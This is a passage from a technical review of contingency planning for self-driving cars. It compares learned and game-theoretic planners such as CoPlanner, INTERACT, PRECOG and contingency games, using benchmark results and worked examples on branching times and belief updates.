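Zhong and colleagues give the three futures equal weight and list this as a limitation. Equal weights are reasonable if the model generates futures in proportion to their true probabilities, but three is a very small sample. A response with a 10 per cent probability is missing from all three futures about 73 per cent of the time, and when it does appear, it usually gets a weight of one third.

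The CoPlanner paper also names the fixed branching time as a weakness. An oncoming car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 56 metres in the four seconds before CoPlanner's branches separate, so its driver may have revealed a decision well before then.

### What contingency scoring added

The most relevant experiment compares scoring methods on Val14 in reactive traffic, with the rest of the system almost unchanged. Results are out of 100, and higher is better.

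| Scoring method | Overall | No collisions | Safe time to collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score over 4 s | 92.95 | 98.21 | 93.38 | 92.67 | 99.64 |
| Ordinary score over 8 s | 91.97 | 98.73 | 95.20 | 89.04 | 98.37 |
| Contingency scoring over 8 s | 93.13 | 98.26 | 94.81 | 94.28 | 99.19 |

Looking further ahead with the ordinary score made the robot safer but less comfortable, and lowered its overall score by almost one point. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to early braking for distant events that might never happen. Scoring each path across several futures restored comfort and kept most of the extra distance from other vehicles, but nearly all the reduction in collisions disappeared.

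Contingency scoring gained only 0.18 points over the ordinary four-second score. Freezing the start also had a small effect. The contingency score was 92.89 when the model generated its futures independently, without a common start.

A hand-written refinement step at the end made a much larger difference, adding about 14 points to CoPlanner's score, which was 79.0 without it. Diffusion Planner, a similar system that generates futures in a single stage, scored 75.3 without refinement and 92.9 with it. On a harder set of scenarios called Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner with refinement outscored CoPlanner by 82.0 to 78.6.

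### INTERACT: one forecast for each intent

INTERACT uses a strong existing forecaster, SMART, but runs it fewer times. For the robot's lane and each neighbouring lane, the planner draws curves that join the lane at earlier or later points, and combines each curve with five target speeds. From the resulting trajectories, it selects five that are as different from one another as possible. The paper calls these *anchors*, and each represents a driving intent.

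SMART then forecasts the traffic for each anchor. After each half-second step, the planner replaces SMART's prediction for the robot with the anchor's next movement. The other vehicles react to the anchor as they would to any other car, and the robot's later movements cannot affect earlier reactions.

The planner next improves each anchor while leaving its forecast unchanged. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, a search that repeatedly samples around the best solutions found so far. In each round, the planner tries 24 small variations in acceleration and steering, keeps the best six, and centres the next round on their average. Ten rounds for each of five anchors give 1,200 candidate plans, but SMART produces only five forecasts.

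A forecast becomes less reliable as the plan moves away from its anchor, so the search maximises

J = S − λ · (mean distance from the anchor)

where S is a driving score and λ is normally 0.1 per metre. The paper calls the penalty a *trust region*. The planner removes it if the anchor itself would lead to a collision, presumably because the robot then needs more freedom to avoid the other vehicle. In those cases, however, the final plan may be furthest from the one that the forecast describes.

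Like DTPP, INTERACT uses one response to each anchor and returns the single trajectory with the best score. Its forecast is a random sample from SMART. If the oncoming driver yields with probability 0.6, the forecast shows the driver yielding in about 60 per cent of planning rounds, and in those rounds the planner does not consider the case where the driver doesn't yield.

This may also be relevant to an experiment on the number of anchors. Increasing the number from one to five improved the results, but going beyond five caused more at-fault collisions on Test14-hard. The paper attributes this to the extra anchors representing riskier manoeuvres. More anchors also give the planner more chances to find a forecast that is favourable by luck.

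### What INTERACT's tests found

The closest rival in several tests was BIBeR, from *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025). BIBeR forecasts five paths for each nearby vehicle without considering the robot's plan. It then adjusts the weights of everyone's paths in turn, lowering those that conflict with what the others are likely to do. This represents mutual reactions without running the network again. The table shows scores in reactive traffic, and its BIBeR entry is for a version that first removes plans that would be unsafe if other cars kept their current speed.

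| Test | DTPP | CoPlanner | BIBeR | INTERACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 66.1 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Test14-hard | 63.7 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| DTPP's 200 dynamic scenarios | 89.8 | – | – | 94.7 |
| interPlan lane changes | 67.9 | – | 84.5 | 89.1 |

On Val14, the three best planners in the table are within half a point of one another. The differences are larger in the harder tests, including the lane changes from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles and obstacles to nuPlan scenes. Other planners beat INTERACT on some tests. TerraZero, a policy that learned by practising in simulation, scored 94.2 on Val14. On interPlan's usual set of 80 scenarios, INTERACT scored 58.3, behind BIBeR's 60.1 and TerraZero's 70.9. On the full set of 335, INTERACT led TerraZero by 79.1 to 71.3.

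The next comparison keeps INTERACT's planner and changes only the forecast.

| Forecast | Test14-hard | interPlan lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the anchor | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Ignores the robot's plan | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Other vehicles keep their speed | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Making the forecast depend on the robot's plan did not help on Test14-hard. In the lane changes, it added 4.4 points, mainly because the robot made faster progress, and none of the three versions caused an at-fault collision. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 30 lane-change scenarios, so one complete failure would lower the score by about three points.

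The choice of anchors had a larger effect than the type of forecast. Without the anchors, the score fell by 13.4 points on Test14-hard and 12.2 in the lane changes. Leaving out the refinement lowered the score by 2.9 and 5.0 points, respectively.

INTERACT is still too slow for nuPlan's replanning interval of a tenth of a second. Creating an anchor took 33 milliseconds, refining it took 32, and each half-second step of the forecast took 17. The standard ten steps bring the total to about 236 milliseconds, even if the computer processes all five anchors in parallel.

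### Do people react to intent or to exact motion?

INTERACT can reuse its forecasts only if other drivers respond to the robot's general intent and not to the details of its movement. The paper calls this its key insight, but its experiments support only a weaker claim. When the researchers removed the trust-region penalty, the robot made more progress but kept a safe time to collision less often, by 6.3 points on Test14-hard and 6.7 in the lane changes. The forecast may have become less reliable as the robot's plan moved away from the anchor within the same manoeuvre, which should not happen if intent alone determines the reactions. But a freer search can also trade safety for progress when the forecast is correct, so the result is not conclusive.

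The simulated traffic cannot settle it either, because it does not respond to the robot's intent. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) explains that in interPlan's lane changes, some cars brake as soon as the robot enters their lane, and others only once it has merged completely. Neither kind reacts to a robot that is moving towards the lane but has not reached it. The gain of 4.4 points therefore shows that the forecasts were useful with cars that respond to the robot's position.

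Learned forecasters are also at a disadvantage with such traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues found that assuming constant speed predicted where these rule-based cars would be over the next tenth of a second better than a learned model did. The learned model came closer when SMART controlled the traffic. In that setting, BIBeR scored 70.0 in the lane changes, while a planner with the same candidate plans and constant-speed forecasts scored 63.4. On Val14, BIBeR was slightly worse, at 87.4 against 88.5. Modelling reactions seems to help when the robot has to negotiate for space, even with more lifelike traffic.

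An experiment with human drivers gives more direct evidence. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 people in a driving simulator to turn left across the path of an automated car. The car had the right of way and approached at one of two speeds. In some trials it kept its speed, and in others it braked for one second and then accelerated for one second back to its original speed.

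This brief slow-down multiplied the odds that people would turn first by about 1.65, even though it left the car only four metres, or about a quarter of a second, behind where it would otherwise have been. The opposite manoeuvre, a brief acceleration followed by braking, had no detectable effect. Small differences in motion can therefore change what people do, but not all of them matter. The participants were all aged 22 to 28, and the researchers had chosen manoeuvres strong enough to notice.

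INTERACT defines an intent by a path and a target speed, and these were the same whether or not the car briefly slowed down. The slow-down therefore did not count as a different intent, even though it could suggest that the car was willing to yield. Over INTERACT's four-second horizon, the movements with and without the slow-down are on average less than three metres apart. The trust region penalises a difference of that size without ruling it out, so the planner could add a similar slow-down during refinement and still use the forecast for a car that never braked. Running SMART again on the five refined plans would reveal changes in its predicted reactions, but would require five more forecasts per planning round.

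## Can a contingency plan be a learned policy instead of a tree?

*Contingencies from Observations*, by Rhinehart and colleagues, plans with a policy that can respond to other road users at every step. Unlike a scenario tree, the policy does not need a list of possible futures or a time at which the robot will be able to tell them apart. It comes from the same neural network that forecasts the other road users' behaviour. The network has already learned how a human driver in the robot's position would react to them, so the planner only has to choose among these ways of reacting.

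### Turning noise into movement

Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues (2019), in *PRECOG*, introduced the basic design of this network. It works step by step and gives the position of road user a at step t as

x_t^a = μ^a(x_1, …, x_t−1, S) + σ^a(x_1, …, x_t−1, S) · z_t^a

Here μ is the mean next position and σ is the spread around it. Both depend on the scene S, which includes a laser scan, and on where all the road users have been so far. The *noise variable* z_t^a is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, independent for each road user and each step. Positions have two coordinates, so z_t^a is a pair of numbers.

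The noise represents factors missing from the network's input, such as a driver's goal or driving style. Two drivers in the same situation behave differently because their noise differs. Each step has only one most likely outcome, but it affects the steps that follow, so complete futures can still separate into distinct modes.

The network makes a forecast by drawing all the noise variables at random. To make a plan, the planner chooses the robot's variables, z^r, and leaves the other agents' variables, z^h, random. This fixes how the robot reacts to the other agents, but its path still depends on what they do.

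### A two-step example

Suppose the robot has edged into the junction and plans two steps ahead. The numbers here are made up. In step 1, the oncoming car moves 4 + 2z metres and the robot moves 1 + 0.5z metres, each with its own z. In step 2, the robot's mean movement is 5 metres, enough to complete the turn, if the oncoming car moved less than 4 metres in step 1, and zero otherwise, because that is what recorded drivers usually did. The spread of the robot's movement is again 0.5 metres. The oncoming car moves on average one metre less than before for each metre the robot advanced in step 1, because its driver reacts to the robot.

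The planner sets both of the robot's noise variables to zero. The table shows two possible draws of the other driver's noise in step 1. That driver's noise in step 2 is also zero.

| Other driver's noise | Other car, step 1 | Robot, step 1 | Other car, step 2 | Robot, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 m | 1 m | 1 m | 5 m (turns) |
| +1 | 6 m | 1 m | 5 m | 0 m (stops) |

The robot's noise is the same in both rows, but its path differs. Its first movement is the same because nothing has happened yet that could distinguish the two rows, so the non-anticipativity rule holds automatically. In a longer plan, the robot's path can likewise start to differ at whichever step the other driver's behaviour does, so nobody has to choose a branching time.

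The search also stays small, because a 25-step plan has 50 noise values for the robot regardless of the number of other road users. The earlier tree for five agents had 4,865 control steps, even with only one split. The planner still has to simulate many draws of the other road users' noise to judge each plan, and a rare response may not appear in any of them.

Choosing the robot's noise instead of its path also avoids some of the misleading evidence in conditional forecasts. If a forecast is conditioned on the robot moving 1 metre and then 5, that path could count as evidence that the other car slowed down. The robot's noise provides no such evidence because it is independent of the other agents' noise. Hidden cues such as eye contact can still distort the forecast.

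### The planning objective

The planner scores each simulated future x with three terms:

J(x) = log q(x | S) + log p(G | x) + C(x)

- **log q(x | S)** is the log-probability of the future under the behaviour model.
- **log p(G | x)** measures how close the robot comes to its goal G, for example a point beyond the junction.
- **C(x)** is a large penalty for breaking a constraint.

The network can calculate the first term exactly because each future corresponds to only one set of noise values. A robot noise value of z lowers the score by z²/2, so a value of 2 lowers it by 2 and a value of 3 by 4.5. This keeps the robot close to how people drive. *PRECOG* (2019) includes the other drivers in this term because a robot judged only on its own path might put them in unusual and precarious situations. After the planner averages over the other drivers' noise, they affect the term only through the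 spread σ in their movements, so the term favours plans that make their behaviour easier to predict.

With f for the network's conversion of noise into paths, the three kinds of planner maximise different quantities:

- **Contingent:** max over z^r of the average of J(f(z^r, z^h)) over the others' noise z^h.
- **Fixed robot path:** max over x^r of the average of J(x^r, x^h) over the others' paths x^h.
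- **Joint choice:** max over both z^r and z^h of J(f(z^r, z^h)).

In the two-step example, the contingent planner turns in one future and stops in the other. The fixed-path planner must choose either 5 metres or 0 metres for both futures. The joint-choice planner sets the other driver's noise to −1, as if it could make that driver slow down.

The contingent objective averages the logarithms of a plan's likelihoods across futures, which makes it cautious. Suppose there are two equally probable futures. Plan A reaches the goal with likelihood 0.9 in one and 0.001 in the other, while plan B has a likelihood of 0.2 in both. A has the higher mean likelihood, 0.45, but its mean logarithm is −3.5, compared with −1.6 for B, so the planner chooses B. Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues averaged logarithms for a numerical reason, to stop one sampled future from dominating the rest.

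A navigation system supplies the goal. The planner finds the best policy, passes only the next position to a simple controller, and then plans again, so the robot does not carry out the whole policy.

### Plans the network cannot express

Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot produce some plans. One reason is that each robot noise value applies in every future. Suppose the robot in the example should turn faster, covering 6 metres in step 2, if the other driver slows down. This requires a noise value of 2. If the other driver keeps going, the same value moves the robot 1 metre further into the junction when it should have stopped. A tree could specify 6 metres in one branch and 0 in the other.

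The planner may be unable to express an ordinary fixed plan. To move 5 metres whatever the other driver does, the robot would need a noise value of 0 in one future and 10 in the other. The best contingency plan is never worse than the best fixed plan when the planner can consider every policy, but this is not guaranteed when it can search only the network's own policies.

Replanning reduces the problem because the planner can choose new noise values once the other driver has reacted, but it cannot add reactions that the network never learned. For example, if no recorded driver backed out of a junction, the network would need extreme noise values to produce a plan that does so, and might not be able to produce one at all.

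### The CARLA benchmark

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) built three test scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator: two involve turning at a junction and one involves overtaking. Their project page shows the decisions in each scenario as a tree. In the overtaking scenario, the robot first decides whether to enter the left lane, and the human driver then may or may not make room. If the robot overtakes aggressively and the driver does not make room, they nearly collide. If the robot enters the lane and waits, it can see what the driver has decided.

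Each planner attempted every scenario 30 times. A run counted as a success only if the robot had no near-collision and finished as quickly as an expert.

| Planner | Successes in the three scenarios, out of 30 each | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 28, 27, 27 | 82 |
| Joint choice | 9, 12, 9 | 30 |
| Fixed robot path | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

These differences are far too large to be chance. The fixed-path planner could score zero without crashing, because a robot that safely lets the oncoming car pass also fails the test. An expert would have edged in and sometimes gone first.

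The fixed-path planner chose among hand-built expert paths, while the contingent planner searched the learned model, so the two differed in more than the form of the plan. But the hand-built paths make a poor network a less likely explanation for the zeros, because the planner had good individual paths available and still could not prepare for both responses. The joint-choice planner has the opposite problem. It commits to a plan as if the other driver will cooperate, so it succeeds mainly when the driver does.

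The researchers also compared their method with recent deep-learning planners, including an adapted version of Multiple Futures Prediction, which chooses a fixed sequence of actions. They report that the planners without contingencies fundamentally failed on the benchmark and that their own method did significantly better.

Another comparison used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. Unlike a fixed-path planner, a policy can learn to edge in and then react. Rhinehart and colleagues say that these scenarios require either a policy or a contingency planner. But PPO has to practise against drivers who respond to it, and it needs a reward, which the researchers shaped by adding intermediate credit to guide the learning. Their own planner learned from recordings and received its goal only when it was driving, so a single model could handle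 all the tasks, including at locations not in its training data.

### How much the benchmark can show

The scenarios suit the method well because the researchers scripted the drivers and the training recordings contained every outcome in the decision trees, so there were examples of what would follow each action the planner might consider. Recordings of real traffic rarely cover so many alternatives. The scripts also leave out hidden cues such as eye contact.

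Only one other car mattered in each scenario. With more cars, the robot would need no more noise values, but the network would have to predict how all the cars affect one another, and the planner would need enough samples to cover the combinations that matter. The tests, all in simulation, are good evidence that a learned policy can solve problems that a fixed path cannot, but they do not test whether the reactions it learns from real traffic are reliable enough to plan with.

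### Road users the robot cannot see

A truck, a building or the top of a hill can hide another car, so the robot may not know whether there is anyone to react to. Packer, Rhinehart and colleagues (2023), in *Is Anyone There?*, extended the method to these situations and called the result Active Visual Planning (AVP).

For each other road user, AVP's network predicts both a path and whether the robot's sensors will detect that road user at each step. Detection depends on where the robot and the road user are, so an oncoming car stays hidden while the robot is behind a truck but may come into view if the robot moves slightly left. The planner again chooses the robot's noise and samples everyone else's. In some samples an oncoming car appears and the robot drops back, while in others the road is clear and it overtakes. The best policy can therefore include moving left to check for oncoming cars,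 without a separate reward for gathering information.

The network learned from a car's incomplete sensor recordings, so nobody had to supply the true positions of hidden vehicles. This matters in practice because a fleet of cars collects this kind of incomplete data.

The project page *active visual planning* (AVP) describes three test scenarios in CARLA: overtaking a truck, driving over a blind summit and crossing a junction with hidden traffic. Packer and colleagues report that AVP performed optimally in closed loop, while methods that ignored hidden road users were either overconfident or underconfident. The training data again came from scripts, which combined cautious, reckless and optimal drivers with the presence or absence of another car, each at a set frequency. The network could therefore learn how often to expect a hidden car in these three places, but on real roads that frequency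 varies with location and time of day.

Some of the same researchers then tried to infer hidden cars directly from camera images. In *CARFF*, Yang, Desai and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn one image into a distribution over possible three-dimensional scenes, some with a hidden car and some without. A controller draws several scenes from this distribution and pauses if only some of them contain a hidden car. The table shows how many of 30 trials ended with the right decision. In the merge, the robot should wait for a fast car and go ahead of a slow one.

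| Controller | Junction, car present | Junction, no car | Merge, fast car | Merge, slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| CARFF, 2 samples | 17 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| CARFF, 10 samples | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CARFF, 35 samples | 30 | 19 | 30 | 22 |

With two samples, the controller missed the hidden car at the junction in 13 of 30 trials. This would be expected if the network included the car in about a third of its samples. If so, ten samples would all miss it only about 1.5 per cent of the time. With 35 samples, the controller made more mistakes in the other direction, because some of the sampled scenes were wrong.

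The perfect scores for ten samples are weaker evidence than they look, because Yang and colleagues tuned the number of samples for each scene and used a single image for all 30 trials. The trials therefore show how much results vary with random sampling, not how well the method copes with different situations. The network also needs images of the specific junction from known camera positions before it can work there. Its controller chooses between two actions and, unlike AVP, does not plan later reactions.

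More recent work handles hidden traffic in other ways. *BeyondSight* (Papais and colleagues, 2026) addresses cars that were visible and then became hidden. In one example, an earlier driving network, SparseDrive, lost track of such a car and planned a path across the car's future route. BeyondSight kept a hypothesis about where the car was and left more room. The contingency planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) uses reachability analysis to guarantee that the robot avoids a collision even if a hidden road user is present. AVP's learned forecasts offer no such guarantee, but they can distinguish places where hidden cars are common from places where they are rare.

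### Separating the robot's choices from everyone else's

Independent noise variables work because they separate what the robot controls from what it does not. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows what can go wrong without this separation. In its example, action 1 earns either 10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 earns either 6 or 4. Action 2 is better both on average (5 against 0) and in the worst case. But Trajectory Transformer, which predicts actions and their results as one sequence, searches for the sequence with the highest return, so it chooses action 1 because one of its sequences earns 10. This is the same mistake as joint choice, and it can arise even if nobody writes an objective that treats the other drivers' actions as the robot's to choose.

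SPLT Transformer trains one network for the robot's policy and another for the rest of the world, each with a small set of hidden codes. A policy code might stand for following the car in front closely or keeping a distance, and a world code for an oncoming driver turning or going straight. The robot still reacts at every step, but the codes stay the same throughout the plan. With four codes of each kind, the planner simulates only 16 combinations, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially.

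The planner then picks the policy code whose worst predicted outcome is best, whereas Rhinehart and colleagues average over futures. Villaflor and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several simulated driving tasks. Using one code for the whole plan makes the search easy, but the code cannot represent a driver who first seems willing to yield and then changes their mind, unless the network has learned that sequence as a single behaviour.

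Networks that plan directly from camera images can also model interaction step by step. *MAPLE* (2026) represents the robot and nearby road users as compact codes inside such a network and predicts their next states together, feeding each prediction into the next. Learned policies control the road users most likely to interact with the robot, and the network only forecasts the movements of the rest. This saves computation, but the forecast movements do not react to the robot's plan, even if one of those road users unexpectedly turns out to matter.

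Mustafa and colleagues, whose planner avoided collisions in the merging tests described earlier, keep the step-by-step forecasts but replace the policy with two nested rounds of sampling. The outer round proposes sequences of robot actions, and the inner round samples how others might respond to each. The planner can therefore consider actions that recorded drivers don't usually take, including ones that test how another driver will react.

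## When will the uncertainty resolve, and can the robot hasten it?

A tree-shaped contingency plan needs a branching time. Many planners fix it in advance, for example at one second in LookOut and four seconds in CoPlanner. But how soon the robot can tell the futures apart depends on how other people move, and sometimes on what the robot does first.

### Branching too early or too late

Suppose the robot is 20 metres from a crossing, travelling at 10 m/s, and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Another car is approaching from the side, and its driver may or may not give way. The robot needs 12.5 metres to stop, so at constant speed it can wait 0.75 seconds before deciding whether to brake. Suppose it needs 1.2 seconds of observation to tell whether the other driver is giving way.

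A plan that branches at 1.2 seconds has the robot brake gently, at about 1.3 m/s², so that it can still stop once it knows what the other car will do. A plan that branches at 0.6 seconds has no braking before then, because it assumes that the robot will know in time. At 0.6 seconds the robot still doesn't know. If it replans, it must brake at about 2.9 m/s² to still be able to stop. If it commits to one branch instead, it may drive into the other car's path.

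A plan that branches too late is overcautious, because its trunk must be safe in every future. A plan that never branches is a fixed plan, and it keeps the robot waiting for a car that may be about to stop, as in the left-turn example.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) shows the danger of branching early with a driving example in which a person might go straight or turn left. The robot's branching time was chosen by rule of thumb, so it observed the person too briefly before it had to choose, and it collided. The paper proposes calculating the longest time the robot could need to learn the person's goal, and branching then. *RACP* (2024) also found that the branching time affects the highest risk the robot faces. Its main tests fixed the branching time at 2.4 seconds.

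### Contingency games

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) makes the branching time a central part of the planning problem. In its main example, the robot is a vehicle approaching a pedestrian who is in the middle of the road and may be heading for either side. The pedestrian's unknown *intent* is θ, and the robot's *belief* b(θ) is the probability it gives to each intent.

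For each intent, the planner computes a pair of trajectories, z_R,θ for the robot and z_H,θ for the human, by solving these problems together:

- The robot minimises Σ_θ b(θ) J_R(z_R,θ, z_H,θ), its expected cost over all intents.
- A human with intent θ minimises J_H,θ(z_R,θ, z_H,θ), their own cost for that intent.

The robot and the human must both avoid collisions. Before the branching time t_b, the robot's controls must be the same for every possible human intent. The human's trajectory can vary with intent from the start, because the human knows their own intent.

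The solution is a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, in which the robot cannot lower its cost by changing only its own trajectories, and neither can the human, whichever of the possible intents they have. "Generalised" means that each agent's trajectory also limits where the other can go. In practice, the solver searches for a local equilibrium, where neither can lower their cost by making small changes to their own trajectories.

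This makes the pedestrian's predicted path depend on the robot's plan. The main simplification is that the belief stays at b(θ) until t_b and then jumps to certainty. Modelling its gradual change exactly would generally make the game intractable.

The two extreme branching times give simpler planners that already existed:

- **Betting on one intent (t_b = 1).** The trajectories share no controls, so each pair is what the planner would compute if it already knew the intent. The robot must pick one pair immediately, usually the most probable. If the two intents are equally likely, the robot has a 50 per cent chance of being on a collision course.
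- **Never expecting to learn (t_b = T, the end of the plan).** The robot has a fixed plan that must be safe for every intent. In the pedestrian example it slows down sharply, because either side of the road might be blocked. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2020) describes an earlier game of this kind, in which the robot takes on more responsibility for avoiding a collision as a hypothesis becomes more probable.

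With an intermediate branching time, the robot can move forward slowly and lean towards the more probable side while keeping a separate continuation for the other. Peters and colleagues compared branching times for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian, using plans of 25 steps of 0.2 seconds. Branching at step 5 gave a lower average cost than never branching. The cost was especially low when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road, because the road would be clear by the time the robot arrived, whichever way the pedestrian went.

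### Updating the belief

After each step, the robot compares the person's new position x with the position its previous plan predicted for each intent. It then applies Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) = p(x | θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ p(x | θ′) b(θ′)

Here p(x | θ) is a normal distribution centred on the predicted position. Its variance, σ², represents how loosely the person follows the prediction, which Peters and colleagues describe as the person's level of rationality. The robot learns less from each observation when σ² is larger.

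The 1.2 seconds in the crossing example came from this rule. Suppose the other driver brakes at 2 m/s² when yielding and otherwise keeps a constant speed. Suppose also that σ is 0.5 metres and the robot starts with a belief of 0.6 that the driver will yield. After one second, the two predicted positions are a metre apart. If the robot observes the car exactly where "yields" predicts, that observation is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under "yields" as under "does not yield". The next table shows how the evidence builds up with an observation every 0.2 seconds if the driver follows one of the predictions exactly.

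| Time | Gap between predictions | Belief in "yields" if the driver yields | Belief in "does not yield" if the driver does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.16 m | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 s | 0.36 m | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 s | 0.64 m | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 s | 1.00 m | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1.2 s | 1.44 m | >0.99 | >0.99 |

At 0.6 seconds, the robot would still estimate that a driver who is not yielding is slightly more likely to yield than not. If it chose the more probable branch then, it would choose the wrong one.

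Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by running the same update on imagined observations. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the *entropy* of the belief,

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log_K b(θ),

where K is the number of intents. Entropy is 1 when all intents are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For each intent, the planner treats the human trajectory from its previous solution as if the robot had observed it, and finds the first step at which the entropy falls to 0.25. The branching time is the latest of these steps.

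With two intents, an entropy of 0.25 corresponds to a belief of about 0.96. In the table, the belief passes this level at 1.0 seconds if the driver yields but only at 1.2 seconds if not, so the plan should branch at 1.2 seconds. Zheng and colleagues give 0.95 as an illustrative threshold for treating another driver's behaviour as settled, and warn that it is only as reliable as the underlying probabilities.

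The estimate is quick to compute because it assumes the person follows the prediction exactly and never replans. A person who hesitates would take longer to reveal their intent. Peters and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.25 by testing several values. A lower threshold would make the robot more cautious.

### What the simulations found

Peters and colleagues then tested the planners in closed loop on the pedestrian example and a motorway scenario where the car ahead might change lanes. Each run lasted 6 seconds, and the robot began by assigning equal probability to the two intents. They used 70 starting states for the other road users and five levels of human rationality.

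Two of the planners relied on a single prediction. One planned for only the most probable intent, and the other assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity. Both failed significantly more often than the planners that kept several hypotheses, which all had failure rates below 1 per cent at every level of rationality.

These safer planners included the one that assumed the uncertainty would never resolve and a contingency game that always assumed it would resolve after one step (t_b = 2). Estimating the branching time therefore made little difference to safety in these tests, but it lowered the cost compared with both planners. The one-step version probably stayed safe because the robot replanned at every step and kept every intent in its plan, so it never had to act on the certainty it had assumed. As in the crossing example, replanning can turn a potential collision into late, hard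 braking.

An "oracle" version did better still. It first simulated the encounter to find when the belief became certain, then used that moment as its branching time. No real robot could do this, because it requires knowing the person's true intent, but it shows that a better estimate of the branching time could lower the cost further. The simulated people followed the same game that the planner solved, so the tests do not show how well the estimate works when the behaviour model is wrong.

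### Other rules for the branching time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MARC*, use the robot's own motion instead of its belief. For each manoeuvre that the robot might choose, such as changing lanes, their planner simulates several futures and compares the robot's states in them. The plan branches at the latest time τ that satisfies

M(s_i, s_j, τ) < θ for every pair of futures i and j, with τ ≤ τ_max,

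where M measures how far apart the robot's simulated states are, and θ here is a threshold. The upper limit τ_max prevents the tree from collapsing into a single trajectory. Li and colleagues prefer to branch late because a longer trunk leaves fewer variables to optimise and gives the robot more time to respond smoothly.

This rule finds when the robot would need to act differently, which may be before it knows which action is right. Suppose the robot in the crossing example keeps its speed in one simulated future and brakes at 2.5 m/s² in the other. With a threshold of one metre, the plan branches after about 0.9 seconds, however long it takes to recognise the driver's intent. If the intent becomes clear much earlier, the rule does little harm, because the robot's movements before the branch would have been similar in both futures.

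Another approach is to measure the statistical distance between forecasts of what the person will do next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use it to find informative situations, which they call critical decision points. For a state s they calculate

M(s) = Σ_i<j D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s)),

where π_i is the forecast of the person's next action if they have goal i, and D is a distance between probability distributions. For example, the recipes for pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so the distance is small at first. It becomes large once the batter is ready, because the cook will then reach for either a pan or a muffin tin. This measure considers one action at a time, whereas the belief update can also add up many weak clues.

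*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* instead calculates the last moment when every branch is still possible. For each predicted mode, the planner computes a driving corridor, which is the set of positions the robot can reach at each time without hitting the other vehicle. It then finds the longest time the robot can stay inside all the corridors at once and still complete any one of them.

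This is a deadline for the decision, not an estimate of when the information will arrive. In the crossing example, the deadline is 0.75 seconds at constant speed, but the robot needs 1.2 seconds to recognise the driver's intent. Braking gently would postpone the deadline. The planner can also replace a corridor that is too restrictive, for example by planning to pass behind a vehicle instead of in front, or shorten its estimated branching time to meet the deadline. Shortening the branching time keeps the plan feasible but assumes that the robot will recognise the intent sooner.

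### Several people and longer tasks

Peters and colleagues' games have only one branching time, even with several people. If the plan branches when the first person's intent becomes clear, it treats the second person's intent as known too early. If it branches only once the second person's intent is clear, the robot can't use what it has learned about the first until then.

Lechardoy and colleagues apply the entropy rule separately at each split in the tree. After assuming an intent for the first person, their method updates the belief about the second person's intent and estimates when it will become clear. This time can differ between branches because the first person's choice affects the encounter with the second.

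In the tests described earlier, the second person started moving 1.2 to 2 seconds late. Both planners succeeded in 62 of the 100 encounters. In those 62, the version with several branching times had a 15 per cent lower cost and 26 per cent less variation in its controls. It still had trouble when the two people were close together, because the robot had little time to adapt between them.

*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) connects contingency games to longer tasks. An upper layer tracks rules such as "never share this area with the other robot" and supplies the relevant intents and goals for each situation. A lower layer solves the contingency game.

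They also developed a faster solver, which replaces strict limits with penalties and uses the fact that most variables affect only a few others. In a crossing scenario from Peters and colleagues' work, it computed a 25-step plan in 6 milliseconds on average, while the next fastest solver took 1.2 seconds. Its trajectories differed slightly from the reference solution.

On a small wheeled robot, the planner ran 20 times a second. In one test, another robot was about to enter an area the two were not allowed to share. A controller without the contingency game drove straight in and broke the rule. With the game, the robot waited nearby and entered sooner after the other had left. This shows that the method can run on real hardware, but the test covered only one scenario, without people.

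### Why a planner may never pay for information

In a contingency game, the robot's current plan has no effect on when information arrives. Peters and colleagues' planner accounts for the robot's influence on the pedestrian's path, but it estimates the branching time before it optimises the plan. It therefore cannot choose an action in order to reveal the pedestrian's intent sooner.

The problem is clearest when a planner assumes that the uncertainty will resolve after one step. At the left turn, such a planner estimates a cost of about 5.8 for staying outside the junction one more moment, because it assumes that the robot will then know what the driver will do. Edging in has a cost of 6.8, so the robot stays where it is. It learns nothing there, so the planner makes the same choice in the next round. The fixed planner also waited, but because it assumed that the robot would never learn anything.

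*Dual control* corrects this by treating each action as having two effects: it moves the robot, and it changes what the robot will know. The planner makes the belief part of the state and minimises

V_t(x, b) = min_u E[c(x, u) + V_t+1(x′, b′)],

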